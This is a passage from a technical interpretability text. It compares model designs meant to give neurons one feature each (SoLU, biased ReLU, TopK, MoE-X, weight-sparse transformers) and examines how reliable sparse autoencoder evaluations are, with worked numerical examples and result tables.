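An extra LayerNorm also helps ordinary models. *NormFormer* (Shleifer, Weston and Ott, 2021) puts one in the same place in transformers that use GELU, along with several other changes designed to even out the size of training updates across layers. In a model with 125 million parameters, leaving out this LayerNorm raised perplexity from 15.88 to 16.14, an increase in loss of about 0.016 nats. GELU doesn't shrink spread-out features the way SoLU does, so the LayerNorm had no comparable suppression to undo.

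This benefit looks too small to explain the whole recovery. In the SoLU study, a 5% difference in model size corresponded to a difference in loss of about 0.01 nats. At that rate, a model that performs as if it were 30–50% smaller has a loss roughly 0.07 to 0.14 nats higher, so a gain of 0.016 nats would make up between a tenth and a quarter of the difference. This is a rough estimate, because the two studies used different models and data.

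SoLU may also need the LayerNorm more than GELU does. If 1,000 neurons all have an input of 1, GELU outputs about 0.84 for each and SoLU outputs 0.001. Such large differences in scale could make training harder even if the model had no features in superposition.

The *NormFormer* result also suggests that SoLU slightly reduces performance. The ordinary models in the performance comparison didn't have the extra LayerNorm. If the LayerNorm had improved them by 0.016 nats as well, the SoLU models would have performed like ordinary models about 8% smaller.

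Adding a LayerNorm also helps layers similar to SoLU. Shen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on ReLU and Softmax in Transformer*, found that adding one after the softmax made MLP layers with a softmax activation equivalent to ReLU layers. Either easier training or restored superposition could explain this result.

Other evidence suggests that SoLU models still represent less than ordinary GELU models, even when the two perform similarly. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, joined the early layers of one small model to the later layers of another and trained only a linear map between them. At every layer they tried, in models with three and four layers, the loss was higher when the early layers came from a SoLU model and the later ones from a GELU model than the other way round. They conjectured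 that SoLU reduces the capacity of the hidden layers.

If so, the LayerNorm doesn't restore everything. But two halves of the same SoLU model also joined more easily than two halves of the same GELU model. The later layers of a SoLU model may therefore be easier to connect to, which would produce the same asymmetry without any difference in capacity. The models were also tiny, with 9.4 and 13 million parameters.

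A cleaner experiment would replace the LayerNorm with one learned number per layer that multiplies all of SoLU's outputs. The output matrix could already make this adjustment, so the extra number could help only by making training easier. If it restored most of the performance, superposition wouldn't be needed to explain the improvement. If only a separate rescaling for each token worked, hidden features would be much more likely.

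### Weak activations with large effects

A more direct approach is to look for the hidden features at work. In *200 COP in MI Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition*, a 2023 list of open problems, Neel Nanda proposed looking for neurons that have a low activation before the LayerNorm but a large effect on the output after it. He suggested starting with a one-layer SoLU model, where this effect is simple to calculate. If $n_i$ is a neuron's value after the LayerNorm and $u_t$ is the unembedding vector for token $t$, the neuron adds

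$$n_i\,\left(w_{\text{out}}^{(i)}\cdot u_t\right)$$

to that token's score, apart from the model's final normalisation. Researchers call this quantity direct logit attribution.

A reader of the list considered such neurons fairly good evidence of hidden features. But a weak activation can also have a large effect because the neuron has large output weights, as in the absolute-value network, which had no LayerNorm. To show that LayerNorm is responsible, one would need to find that the large effects occur on tokens where the standard deviation is unusually small.

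Nanda also suggested checking whether the amount of rescaling varies between inputs, and whether the whole layer sometimes has a large effect even though no single neuron does. The second result would be expected if a feature is spread thinly over many neurons.

Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues tried all three ideas on the one-layer model at a hackathon. In *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing* (2023), they found that the rescaling did vary. It grew as ordinary sentences got longer and as a single word was repeated more times. With random words, it peaked at around 15 tokens and declined steadily beyond 25.

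In the main test, the researchers took the 10% of neurons with the smallest values at each token, removed those values after the LayerNorm, and measured the change in loss. They found no separate group of weak activations with large effects. Repeating the test with all activations gave the same result.

This is weak evidence against hidden features. A neuron's value can be low for that neuron and still rank high in the layer on a particular token. In the earlier example, the French neuron had a value of 0.14 on a formula, which put it among the ten highest of 1,000 neurons, so choosing the lowest 10% at each token would have excluded it. Repeating the test with all activations avoids this problem, but removing any one neuron would still have little effect if many others carried the same feature.

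Bagiński and colleagues also looked for tokens on which the layer mattered but no neuron stood out, and found that LayerNorm didn't scale them up more than others. They measured scaling by comparing the average value after the LayerNorm with the average before it. LayerNorm subtracts the average, so this is a poor measure of rescaling, and the standard deviation would have been better. They warned that they hadn't carefully checked their results and left the question unresolved.

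A stronger version of the test would start from a suspected feature, such as chemical formulas, and use an SAE to find all the neurons that carry it. Removing the feature's small activations from all of those neurons at once, after the LayerNorm, would show whether the model depends on them. Nanda's small models would suit this experiment because they include pairs that share starting weights and training data order and differ only in whether they use SoLU or GELU.

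Some researchers used SoLU because its neurons were supposed to be easier to interpret. *Neuron to Graph* (2023), for example, tested an automatic method for describing neurons on a six-layer SoLU model with 3,072 neurons per layer. But *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, calls SoLU transformers uncommon and says the approach fails to explain more complex neurons in the later layers of large models. Bricken and colleagues also gave up on sparse activations after experimenting with one active neuron at a time, and turned to SAEs.

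Barez and colleagues now describe the return of hidden features through LayerNorm as an established property of SoLU. The mathematics shows that this can happen, but the direct evidence that it does is still mostly the informal comparison of activations before and after the LayerNorm. Barez and colleagues also see the effect as a reason to constrain the whole network during training, since a model with constraints on only one layer's activations can still compress features elsewhere.

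## Other model designs that aim at one feature per neuron

SoLU made neurons look cleaner partly by shrinking weak responses that the next step enlarged again. Other designs change where training starts, how many neurons can be active at once, or how many connections each neuron has. They differ a lot in their drawbacks and also in how their designers tested them, and several of the tests would have missed a weak second feature.

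### Training choices in toy models

Jermyn and colleagues trained small networks to recover 512 features that a random projection had compressed into 64 dimensions. Each feature was present in one input in 64, so a typical input contained eight. The hidden layer had 1,024 ReLU neurons, enough for every feature to have its own. Networks trained at different learning rates, which set the size of each update, reached the same loss, but higher rates produced many more monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. The other four had neurons with ratios between 0.9 and 0.999.

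The monosemantic neurons had negative biases and the polysemantic ones had positive biases, so the researchers tried starting every bias near −1. No neuron fires at that value, so the network can't learn. They added a weight decay that slowly pulled the biases towards zero until neurons began to fire, and switched it off for the second half of training. The networks then became highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with a similar loss.

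Two random directions in 64 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.125, so nearly every feature changes nearly every neuron's input a little. A negative bias filters out these small changes. The method also worked with GELU, but only when the biases started close to −1, near the lowest point of the GELU curve. Networks with SoLU behaved so differently that the researchers stopped without a clear result.

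On a harder task, computing absolute values, a negative starting bias was enough only with a high learning rate or a slower decay. When a typical input contained about twice as many features as there were dimensions, almost no monosemantic neurons were left. Even the most monosemantic networks kept a group of highly polysemantic neurons, about as many as there were input dimensions (33, 65 and 130 neurons for 32, 64 and 128 dimensions). Together, these neurons add a little to each feature's output in proportion to its strength, so the layer still carries the small shared signals, but in separate neurons.

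The monosemanticity ratio is stricter than any test on a language model, because it counts every positive response, however weak. But it is measured by switching on one feature at a time, so it can miss a second feature when the neuron has a negative bias. Suppose a neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(a+0.2b-0.3)$. Feature A alone gives 0.7 and feature B alone gives 0, so the ratio is 1.00. When A is present, adding B raises the activation to 0.9, an increase of more than a quarter, but the ratio does not reflect this. Such combinations are common, since a typical input has eight features.

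### Activation functions compared on chess

Chess gives researchers a list of features to check against, because the position of every piece is known. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, trained eight-layer transformers on written records of games and compared the neurons in the sixth layer with 768 facts about the board, such as whether there is a white queen on a particular square. They used two scores:

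- **Coverage** takes each fact, finds the neuron and activation threshold that detect it best, and averages the resulting F1 scores.
- **Reconstruction** uses only neurons that are right at least 95% of the time when they exceed a threshold, and measures how well they recover the whole board.

| Activation function | Validation loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
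| ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| GEGLU (gated) | 0.209 | 0.255 | 0.394 |
| SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |

Ordinary GELU had the best interpretability scores, and SoLU had the worst reconstruction. Yang and colleagues conclude that many claims about interpretable architectures should be re-examined. But the gated model may have scored low because both measures set the threshold as a fraction of the neuron's maximum activation. They therefore ignore negative activations, where a gated neuron may represent a second feature.

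Neither score penalises a weak secondary feature. If a neuron activates at 5 for one fact and 0.5 for another, a threshold at 20% of the maximum removes the second response, and the neuron counts as a perfect detector of the first fact. SoLU's poor result therefore comes from strong activations, even though one would expect each neuron's strong activations in this model to represent a single feature.

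### Keeping only the strongest activations

The most direct way to limit how many neurons share the work is to switch most of them off. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, applied the TopK rule from SAEs to the MLP layers of a language model:

$$\text{MLP}(x)=W_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}x)).$$

The TopK step keeps only the $K$ largest activations on each token. The researchers trained 35 five-layer models with different widths and values of $K$ on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They chose one with 8,192 neurons per layer and $K=8$ for closer study. The layer applies no normalisation after the TopK step, so a removed response can't come back the way it can in SoLU.

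In the interpretability test, GPT-4o-mini described each of 100 random neurons using the examples that most activated the neuron. It then used the description to sort 20 new examples, ten that activated the neuron and ten that didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, smallest | 256 | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
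| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse, $K=8$ | 8,192 | 0.866 |

The sparse model scored 43% higher than the dense model with equal loss. Most of the gain must come from the TopK rule, since extra width alone raised the score only to 0.667.

The test favours the primary feature, because the researchers drew the active examples in proportion to activation strength. Suppose features A and B are equally common and give activations of 5 and 0.5. B then supplies about 9% of the active examples, so a description that mentions only A could score about 0.95. If the examples were a random sample of active tokens, half would come from B and the same description would score 0.75. A very common secondary feature would still lower the score. In the earlier example, where B was 20 times as common as A, B would supply two thirds of the active examples.

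Korznikov and colleagues also published examples at about half and a tenth of the maximum activation for 20 random neurons. Many of these weaker examples fit the same topic as the strongest ones. One neuron fires most strongly on "learned a hard lesson" and weakly on "learned that", which looks like a graded response. Another fires most strongly on the colon or dash before a surprise, as in "something they had never seen before: a dead bird". Two of its four weak examples involve noticing something strange or special, but the other two are "that" in "she heard that" and "It" in a sentence about regretting a thrown telephone. Four examples are too few to tell whether those two belong to a second feature.

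Weak responses may also remain in some places, because TopK keeps the eight largest activations even when all of them are small. If chemical formulas activate the French neuron at 0.5, that response is kept only on tokens where fewer than eight other neurons are stronger. As with SoLU, the best place to search is therefore text that activates no neuron strongly.

The cost in width is moderate. Over all 35 models, the loss roughly followed

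$$L=1.696\,M^{-0.038}K^{-0.015},$$

where $M$ is the number of neurons divided by the size of the residual stream (256). By this formula, cutting $K$ from 64 to 8 takes about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the loss constant. Against a dense model the difference is larger, since the chosen model needed eight times as many neurons for the same loss. It must also calculate the input to all 8,192 neurons before it can pick eight. Narrow models on children's stories are weak evidence about what a large model would pay.

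Korznikov and colleagues then did the reverse and trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each sparse neuron corresponded mainly to about 20 dense ones, while about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of each dense neuron's association. One dense neuron combined body parts, time expressions and two other unrelated patterns. The experiment realistically illustrates how a narrow layer comes to have many small responses. However, the association is based on average activations, so it also includes sparse neurons that merely tend to be active at the same time.

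The sparse model's known neurons also allowed a check on SAEs. An SAE with the right number of features and the right sparsity recovered the neurons' output vectors with an average best cosine similarity of 0.465. A transcoder, which predicts the layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. Candidate secondary features from an SAE may therefore be inaccurate even when its feature count and sparsity are right.

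### Sparse experts

A mixture of experts replaces one MLP with several smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Yang and colleagues point out that such a layer is equivalent to one wide MLP in which most neurons are off. Their model, MoE-X, has eight experts and uses two per token. It uses ReLU, so many neurons in the chosen experts also output exactly zero.

An ordinary router learns a score for each expert. MoE-X instead prefers the experts that it expects to have the fewest active neurons, and estimates this number without running them:

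1. For each coordinate $i$ of the input $x$, take the mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$ of the weights that connect it to the expert's neurons.
2. Treat the weights as random draws from normal distributions. The input to a neuron in that expert then has mean $\mu_h=\sum_i\mu_i x_i$ and variance $\sigma_h^2=\sum_i\sigma_i^2x_i^2$.
3. A ReLU neuron is active if its input is positive, so an expert with $D$ neurons should have about $D\,\Phi(\mu_h/\sigma_h)$ active ones, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.
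4. Give the expert the score $-\text{erf}(\mu_h/\sqrt2\,\sigma_h)$, which rises as that number falls. Keep the two highest scores and turn them into weights with a softmax.

Suppose three experts with 2,048 neurons each have $\mu_h/\sigma_h$ equal to 0, −1 and −2. The rule predicts 1,024, 325 and 47 active neurons. It drops the first expert and gives the second and third weights of about 0.43 and 0.57. The score depends on the experts' own parameters, so training also pushes them towards sparser activity. With ReLU experts, the new router lowered the average number of active neurons from about 313 to 166.

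On chess, with the same number of active parameters, the results were:

| Model | Validation loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| Same, with the new router | – | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| Same, with ReLU | – | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X (both) | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

ReLU accounts for most of the gain in reconstruction and the router adds little. The comparison with the dense model also favors MoE-X. MoE-X has 16,384 neurons in total and the dense model has 4,096, and the larger pool is an advantage because coverage is based on the best neuron for each fact. Training matters even more, because MoE-X started from the weights of a trained dense model. When Yang and colleagues trained it from scratch, its reconstruction score was 0.657, slightly below the 0.674 of a dense model that they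 trained for longer.

For ordinary text, the MoE-X paper used a test that covers weak activations. Llama 3.1 70B described 1,000 random neurons based on randomly chosen examples that activated them, then judged whether new snippets would activate them. Of the 100 activating snippets for each neuron, ten came from each tenth of the activation distribution. The small MoE-X matched an SAE on GPT-2 small, and the medium one did better.

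This test would detect a common secondary feature. In the example with 1,000 tokens of A and 20,000 of B, about 95 of the 100 active snippets would contain B, and a description of A alone would score barely above chance. But if B were a hundred times rarer than A, only about one snippet would contain it. A good score also doesn't mean that a neuron has only one feature, because the describing model sees weak examples too and can mention both features.

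MoE-X performed well as a language model. On one standard collection of web text, the small version had a perplexity of 19.4 (lower is better), compared with 22.8 for GPT-2 small and 18.4 for an ordinary mixture of experts. The medium version scored 14.8, better than both the corresponding GPT-2 model (17.2) and the ordinary mixture of experts (15.4). However, MoE-X needs memory for all eight experts, and the small version uses 180 million parameters per token, compared with 124 million for GPT-2 small.

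Routing could remove some secondary features. If French text and chemical formulas always go to different experts, the neuron that detects French never receives a formula. But the router chooses experts by expected sparsity rather than topic, so both could still go to the same expert.

### Why removing connections might work better

Limiting how many neurons can be active at once does little to discourage features that rarely occur together from sharing a neuron. A neuron that responds to both French and formulas counts as one active neuron on a token of either kind, and giving each feature its own neuron would not lower that count. This fits the experiment in which Bricken and colleagues allowed only one active neuron at a time and still found polysemantic neurons.

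A limit on connections works differently. The French neuron can respond to formulas only if it has a connection to some coordinate of the residual stream that carries them, and that connection uses up part of the budget whether or not a formula is present. If feature $j$ has strength $f_j$ and direction $v_j$ in the stream, it changes the neuron's input by

$$f_j\sum_{c\in S}w_c\,v_{j,c},$$

where $S$ is the set of stream coordinates the neuron is connected to. In a dense model, $S$ contains all of them, and the sum is almost never exactly zero. With 2,048 coordinates, a random feature typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with the neuron's weights.

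If the neuron instead has four connections and each feature occupies four coordinates, all chosen at random, a given feature has only about a 0.8% chance of reaching the neuron. If it does so through one shared coordinate, the cosine is about 0.25 (with entries of equal size). On these assumptions, secondary features would become much rarer but stronger, and so easier to find. The argument fails if single coordinates carry several features, because one connection would then deliver all of them.

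Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models of this kind on Python code. After every update, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually tightening the limit over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. This rule first removes small weights, which are an obvious source of weak secondary responses. The models also had a mild limit on activations, which left a quarter of them nonzero.

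Jermyn and colleagues had tried sparse connections in their toy networks and found a much higher loss. But they chose the connections at random before training, while Gao and colleagues determined which to keep during training.

Gao and colleagues tested their models on 20 small tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, a set of neurons and other units that could do the task while all other units stayed at their average values. The circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same training loss. In the quotation-mark circuit, one neuron detects an opening quote of either kind, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones.

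A circuit for one task is poor evidence about a neuron's other features, because text from that task may never activate them. The researchers did check the units in the quotation-mark circuit on general code, and found that some but not all had one meaning there. They acknowledge that in harder tasks, concepts are still spread over units that also do other things, though much less than in dense models. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicated the main results but found evidence that the circuits don't reflect what the full model computes, which makes their small size harder to interpret.

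One of the circuits shows how weak activations can be meaningful without a second feature. To close nested lists, the model stores how deeply they are nested as the size of a single number in the residual stream. This number is an average over the preceding text, so it shrinks in very long lists, and the model then closes nested lists with the wrong bracket.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because current chips are built for dense matrices. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls this a terrible drawback that comes with the benefit of knowing that the connections contain no interference weights. Using a sparse model may not require replacing the original dense one. In preliminary experiments, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing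 dense model, with learned maps between their activations. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark also changed the dense model's prediction.

### What single weights reveal

The best evidence about secondary features in these models comes from Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They removed one weight at a time from MLP layers, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model describe those tokens with up to 100 simple rules, such as "the token is *import* or *from*".

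To score a rule $f$, they compared four losses: $L_0$ for the intact model, $L_\varnothing$ without the weight, $L_f$ with the weight present only where the rule holds, and $L_{\neg f}$ with the weight present only where it doesn't.

$$\text{recovery}=1-\frac{L_f-L_0}{L_\varnothing-L_0}, \qquad \text{inverse}=1-\frac{L_{\neg f}-L_0}{L_\varnothing-L_0}.$$

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it where the rule holds cuts the rise to 0.0001, and restoring it everywhere else cuts it only to 0.00095. Recovery is then 0.90 and inverse is 0.05. A weight passed if recovery was at least 0.75, inverse was at most 0.25 and the rule held on no more than half of all tokens. The strictest version of the test required a reliably high average over ten new samples of text:

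| Model | Nonzero weights that passed on one new sample | Passed the strictest test |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Weight-sparse, simple stories (Drori) | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories (Drori) | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia, 70 million parameters) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models have the same architecture, so they make the fairest comparison. Part of the gap is probably because single weights in sparse models have larger effects, which are easier to measure and describe. Even so, most nonzero weights in the sparse models failed. The rules could refer only to nearby tokens, so a weight for a feature such as "this refers to a person" would fail even if it had one clear role.

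The method can also split up a neuron that looks simple. One neuron in the Python model fires mainly on numbers. It has nine nonzero input weights, and their rules fall into groups such as one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. Those are narrower versions of one feature. A neuron in the sparse story model looks like a detector of speech verbs such as "whispered". Of its 86 nonzero input weights, the 20 with the strongest effects had several roles:

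| Role suggested by the rule | Weights |
|---|---|
| Raise the neuron's input on speech verbs | 6 |
| Lower it on verbs of thinking, such as "believed" | 3 |
| Lower it on "would" and "could" | 1 |
| Respond to commas and full stops | 7 |
| Respond to other specific words or patterns | 3 |

Some of these are weak candidates, and the rule for "would" and "could" failed the test. The researchers also examined the neuron's value before GELU, which turns strongly negative inputs into almost zero. The weights for verbs of thinking therefore mostly keep the neuron's output near zero on words that resemble its primary feature, rather than giving it a second set of activations.

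This approach could find a secondary feature that reading activations would miss, if a separate weight carries the feature and removing that weight has a measurable effect. It is less sensitive when one weight carries both features, because a weight can pass even if a quarter of its effect falls on text that its rule doesn't cover.

These results make it plausible that fewer connections mean fewer secondary features, but nobody in these studies counted secondary features directly. Gao and colleagues found that adding some activation sparsity to weight sparsity helped, but too much worsened the trade-off between ability and circuit size. They also report that sparse weights allow more neurons to be active before features become polysemantic. A more direct experiment would choose neurons with equally clear top examples from the sparse and dense story models, then score random snippets from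 every activation band.

### Choosing a design

The right design depends mostly on the model's size and purpose. Negative starting biases are easy enough to try in any design with ReLU neurons. A mixture of experts with ReLU is the most practical option for a model that must also perform well. Weight sparsity makes sense when the model can be small and the aim is to trace every input to a neuron. With all of these designs, the trained neurons still need testing at low activations.

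| Design | What it limits | Main cost | Would the published test notice a weak second feature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative starting biases | Firing on weak inputs | Little, given enough neurons; shown only in toy networks | Yes, if the feature activates the neuron by itself |
| SoLU with LayerNorm | Weak activations, until LayerNorm rescales them | Under 1% slower training | No, the main test used top examples |
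| TopK activations | Active neurons per token | About eight times as many neurons for equal loss in a small model | Only if the feature is common enough to offset its weak activations |
| MoE-X | Active experts, and active neurons within them | Memory for all the experts | On ordinary text, yes if the feature is common; on chess, no |
| Weight sparsity | Connections per neuron | 100 to 1,000 times the computation | Circuit size: no. Single-weight test: yes, if a separate weight carries the feature and has a measurable effect |

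## Deciding whether the recovered features are the most important ones

Every method for finding features misses some, so finding three features for the French neuron doesn't by itself show that those three matter more than any the method missed. Which features matter most depends on how one measures importance, and different measures can rank the same features in opposite orders.

### Five measures of importance

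| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Frequency | Share of tokens on which the feature is active |
| Share of variance | Frequency times average squared strength, divided by the total variance of the activations |
| Rise in loss | Average increase in loss per token after removing the feature |
| Effect on one task | Change in the score on that task after removing the feature |
| Harm if missed | Chance that the feature comes up when people use the model, times the cost of not knowing about it |

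The formula for variance is approximate. It works best for rare features whose directions barely overlap.

Consider two features, P and Q:

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 2% | 0.01% |
| Squared strength when active | 0.25 | 16 |
| Cost of removal, per active token | 0.001 nats | 0.5 nats |
| Contribution to variance | 0.005 | 0.0016 |
| Rise in loss, averaged over all tokens | 0.00002 nats | 0.00005 nats |

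P is active far more often and contributes about three times as much variance, but removing Q damages the model's predictions 2.5 times as much as removing P. The ranking can also change with the task. If Q responds to chemical formulas and is active on 5% of the tokens in chemistry papers, removing it raises the loss there by 0.025 nats per token, 500 times the average increase over all text. Removing it might change nothing on a test of French grammar.

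Harm is different because it depends on facts outside the model. Suppose a third feature, R, responds to instructions for making a nerve agent. It is active on one token in ten million, where its squared strength is 4 and removing it raises the loss by 0.1 nats. R contributes 0.0000004 to the variance and 0.00000001 nats to the loss, thousands of times less than P or Q. But if someone used the neuron's description to argue that the neuron has nothing to do with weapons, R would matter most.

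Features can also duplicate each other, so the effects of removing them one at a time don't add up to the effect of removing the whole group.

An SAE learns by reducing squared error, so it effectively ranks features by variance. If we ignore the sparsity penalty, an SAE that can learn only one of the two features would learn P, even though Q affects the predictions more.

### SAEs find the frequent features first

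In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested four types of SAE on artificial activations. They generated 3,200 features as random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Each SAE had 3,200 learned features and a target of 20 active at a time, matching the data. The researchers then compared each true feature with the closest learned direction.

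They measured reconstruction by explained variance:

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\mathbb{E}[h]\|^2}.$$

This is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that is no better than always predicting the average.

When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any learned direction. The researchers attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on how many features can be active for each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

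In the more realistic version, feature frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in a hundred, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

These figures can both be true because some features are active much more often than others. The most frequent 8% of the features account for about 55% of all activity. The rarest half account for only 0.7%, so an SAE could miss all of them and lose less than 1% of the variance. But the explained variance is 71%, which is more than 55%, so some of it must come from learned features that match nothing real, or from recovered features that were active when the true ones weren't.

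This test was hard because, with 20 features active in 100 dimensions, the other 19 typically disturb the reading of any one by roughly 0.5, compared with a typical feature strength of 1. TopK's near-perfect score shows that the problem is solvable when frequencies are equal, but nobody knows how closely this amount of overlap resembles a real MLP layer. The features were also independent of each other, unlike real features.

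### Partly random SAEs

Real activations come without a list of true features, so Korznikov and colleagues used a different kind of check. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, then trained versions in which some parts could learn little or nothing:

- In the frozen decoder, every direction stays at its random starting value.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting value must stay at or above 0.8.
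- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine what activates each learned feature stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder can learn.

If the usual tests measure how well an SAE has found the model's features, the fully trained version should win easily. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs in the middle of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active features per token and averages over three training runs:

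| | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Probing measures how accurately a classifier can recognise a concept, such as a person's profession, from one or five learned features, with chance accuracy at 0.5. Editing tests whether changing learned features can alter one fact without affecting others, for instance by making the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its inhabitants speak French. In a separate test of automated descriptions, the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88.

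These results are a good reason to distrust a high score without a baseline, but the random versions did not match the trained SAE on every measure. The soft-frozen decoder came close on descriptions and editing, while a different baseline, the frozen decoder, came close on single-feature probing. Over all models and layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-feature probing, and 20 of 30 for editing.

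The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can also have a cosine of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that value that is useful in training. That leaves a lot of room for learning, since two random directions in Gemma's residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02. But raising the minimum cosine to 0.95 reduces the 0.6 to 0.31, and the editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681. Learning good directions therefore seems to contribute surprisingly little to that score.

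The editing test also has a weakness, because an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. The score averages whether the chosen fact changed and whether the others stayed the same. In a later layer of Gemma, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.512 and the baselines scored between 0.491 and 0.509. Scores this close to 0.5 suggest that none of the edits worked well, so the tie is weak evidence that random directions are as good as learned ones.

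Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. Similarly, a clear description or a successful edit is weak evidence for a suspected secondary feature until one knows how often a partly random SAE would produce the same result.

### Testing the tests

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, cites the random baselines and measures how much the test scores vary by chance when the same test is run repeatedly on one SAE. For single-feature probing, the scores from two single runs must differ by about 0.035 to be reliably different. The gap between 0.721 and 0.692 is smaller, although averaging over three runs makes it somewhat more informative. A newer version of the test uses 113 datasets instead of 5, which lowers the threshold to 0.004, so the comparison with random baselines would be worth repeating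 on that version.

Chanin also tried several tests on 35 SAEs trained on artificial data. Probing scores mostly rose with the share of true features an SAE had recovered, but they leveled off too early. When the classifier could use 16 learned features, its accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, even though the average similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A test of removing misleading correlations did worse, ranking a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the trained ones.

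*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) supplied the artificial data, which has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features occur together or only when a more general feature is present. The SAEs have 4,096 learned features, so they can't represent all the true ones. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose learned features one at a time and subtract each one before choosing the next, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, which makes the features overlap more, Matching Pursuit explained more variance but recovered the features less well. A flexible method can use accidental overlaps to fit the activations without finding the features that produced them.

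Matryoshka SAEs, by contrast, reconstructed poorly but had the best recovery. But when Korznikov and colleagues ran four types of SAE on the same benchmark with their own settings, Matryoshka had the lowest recovery and TopK the highest. It is therefore too early to recommend one type for finding rare features.

The best SAE in *SynthSAEBench* detected the true features with an average F1 of about 0.88, while classifiers trained on labelled examples of each feature reached 0.974. Classifiers also seem to do better in real models. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compared the two approaches under difficult conditions such as scarce data and wrong labels, and according to Chanin, logistic regression did better. If someone already suspects that a layer represents chemical formulas, a classifier is the better way to detect them. SAEs are more useful for suggesting features that nobody has thought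 of.

Another control is to randomise the language model and train a normal SAE on it. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model. The new SAE found many features for single tokens such as "span" and "nature". Most of its other features responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX or code, and the team couldn't find convincing descriptions for them. Automated scores don't always distinguish such features from those of a trained model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that, in many settings, SAEs had similar description and reconstruction scores whether the model was trained or random.

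Text has its own structure, so some of the features an SAE learns will be easy to describe even if the model has learned nothing. A feature's effect on the model's predictions is better evidence of its importance, as it was for the Arabic feature, because SAE training doesn't use those predictions.

### Loss recovered and the long tail

One way to measure how much a whole set of features explains is to replace the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and see how much worse the model predicts text. Researchers usually report this as the share of loss recovered:

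$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{model}}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the normal loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss with the reconstruction, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss with all the layer's activations set to zero. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues reported 79% for their SAE with 4,096 learned features and 94.5% for one with 131,072 features and a low sparsity penalty.

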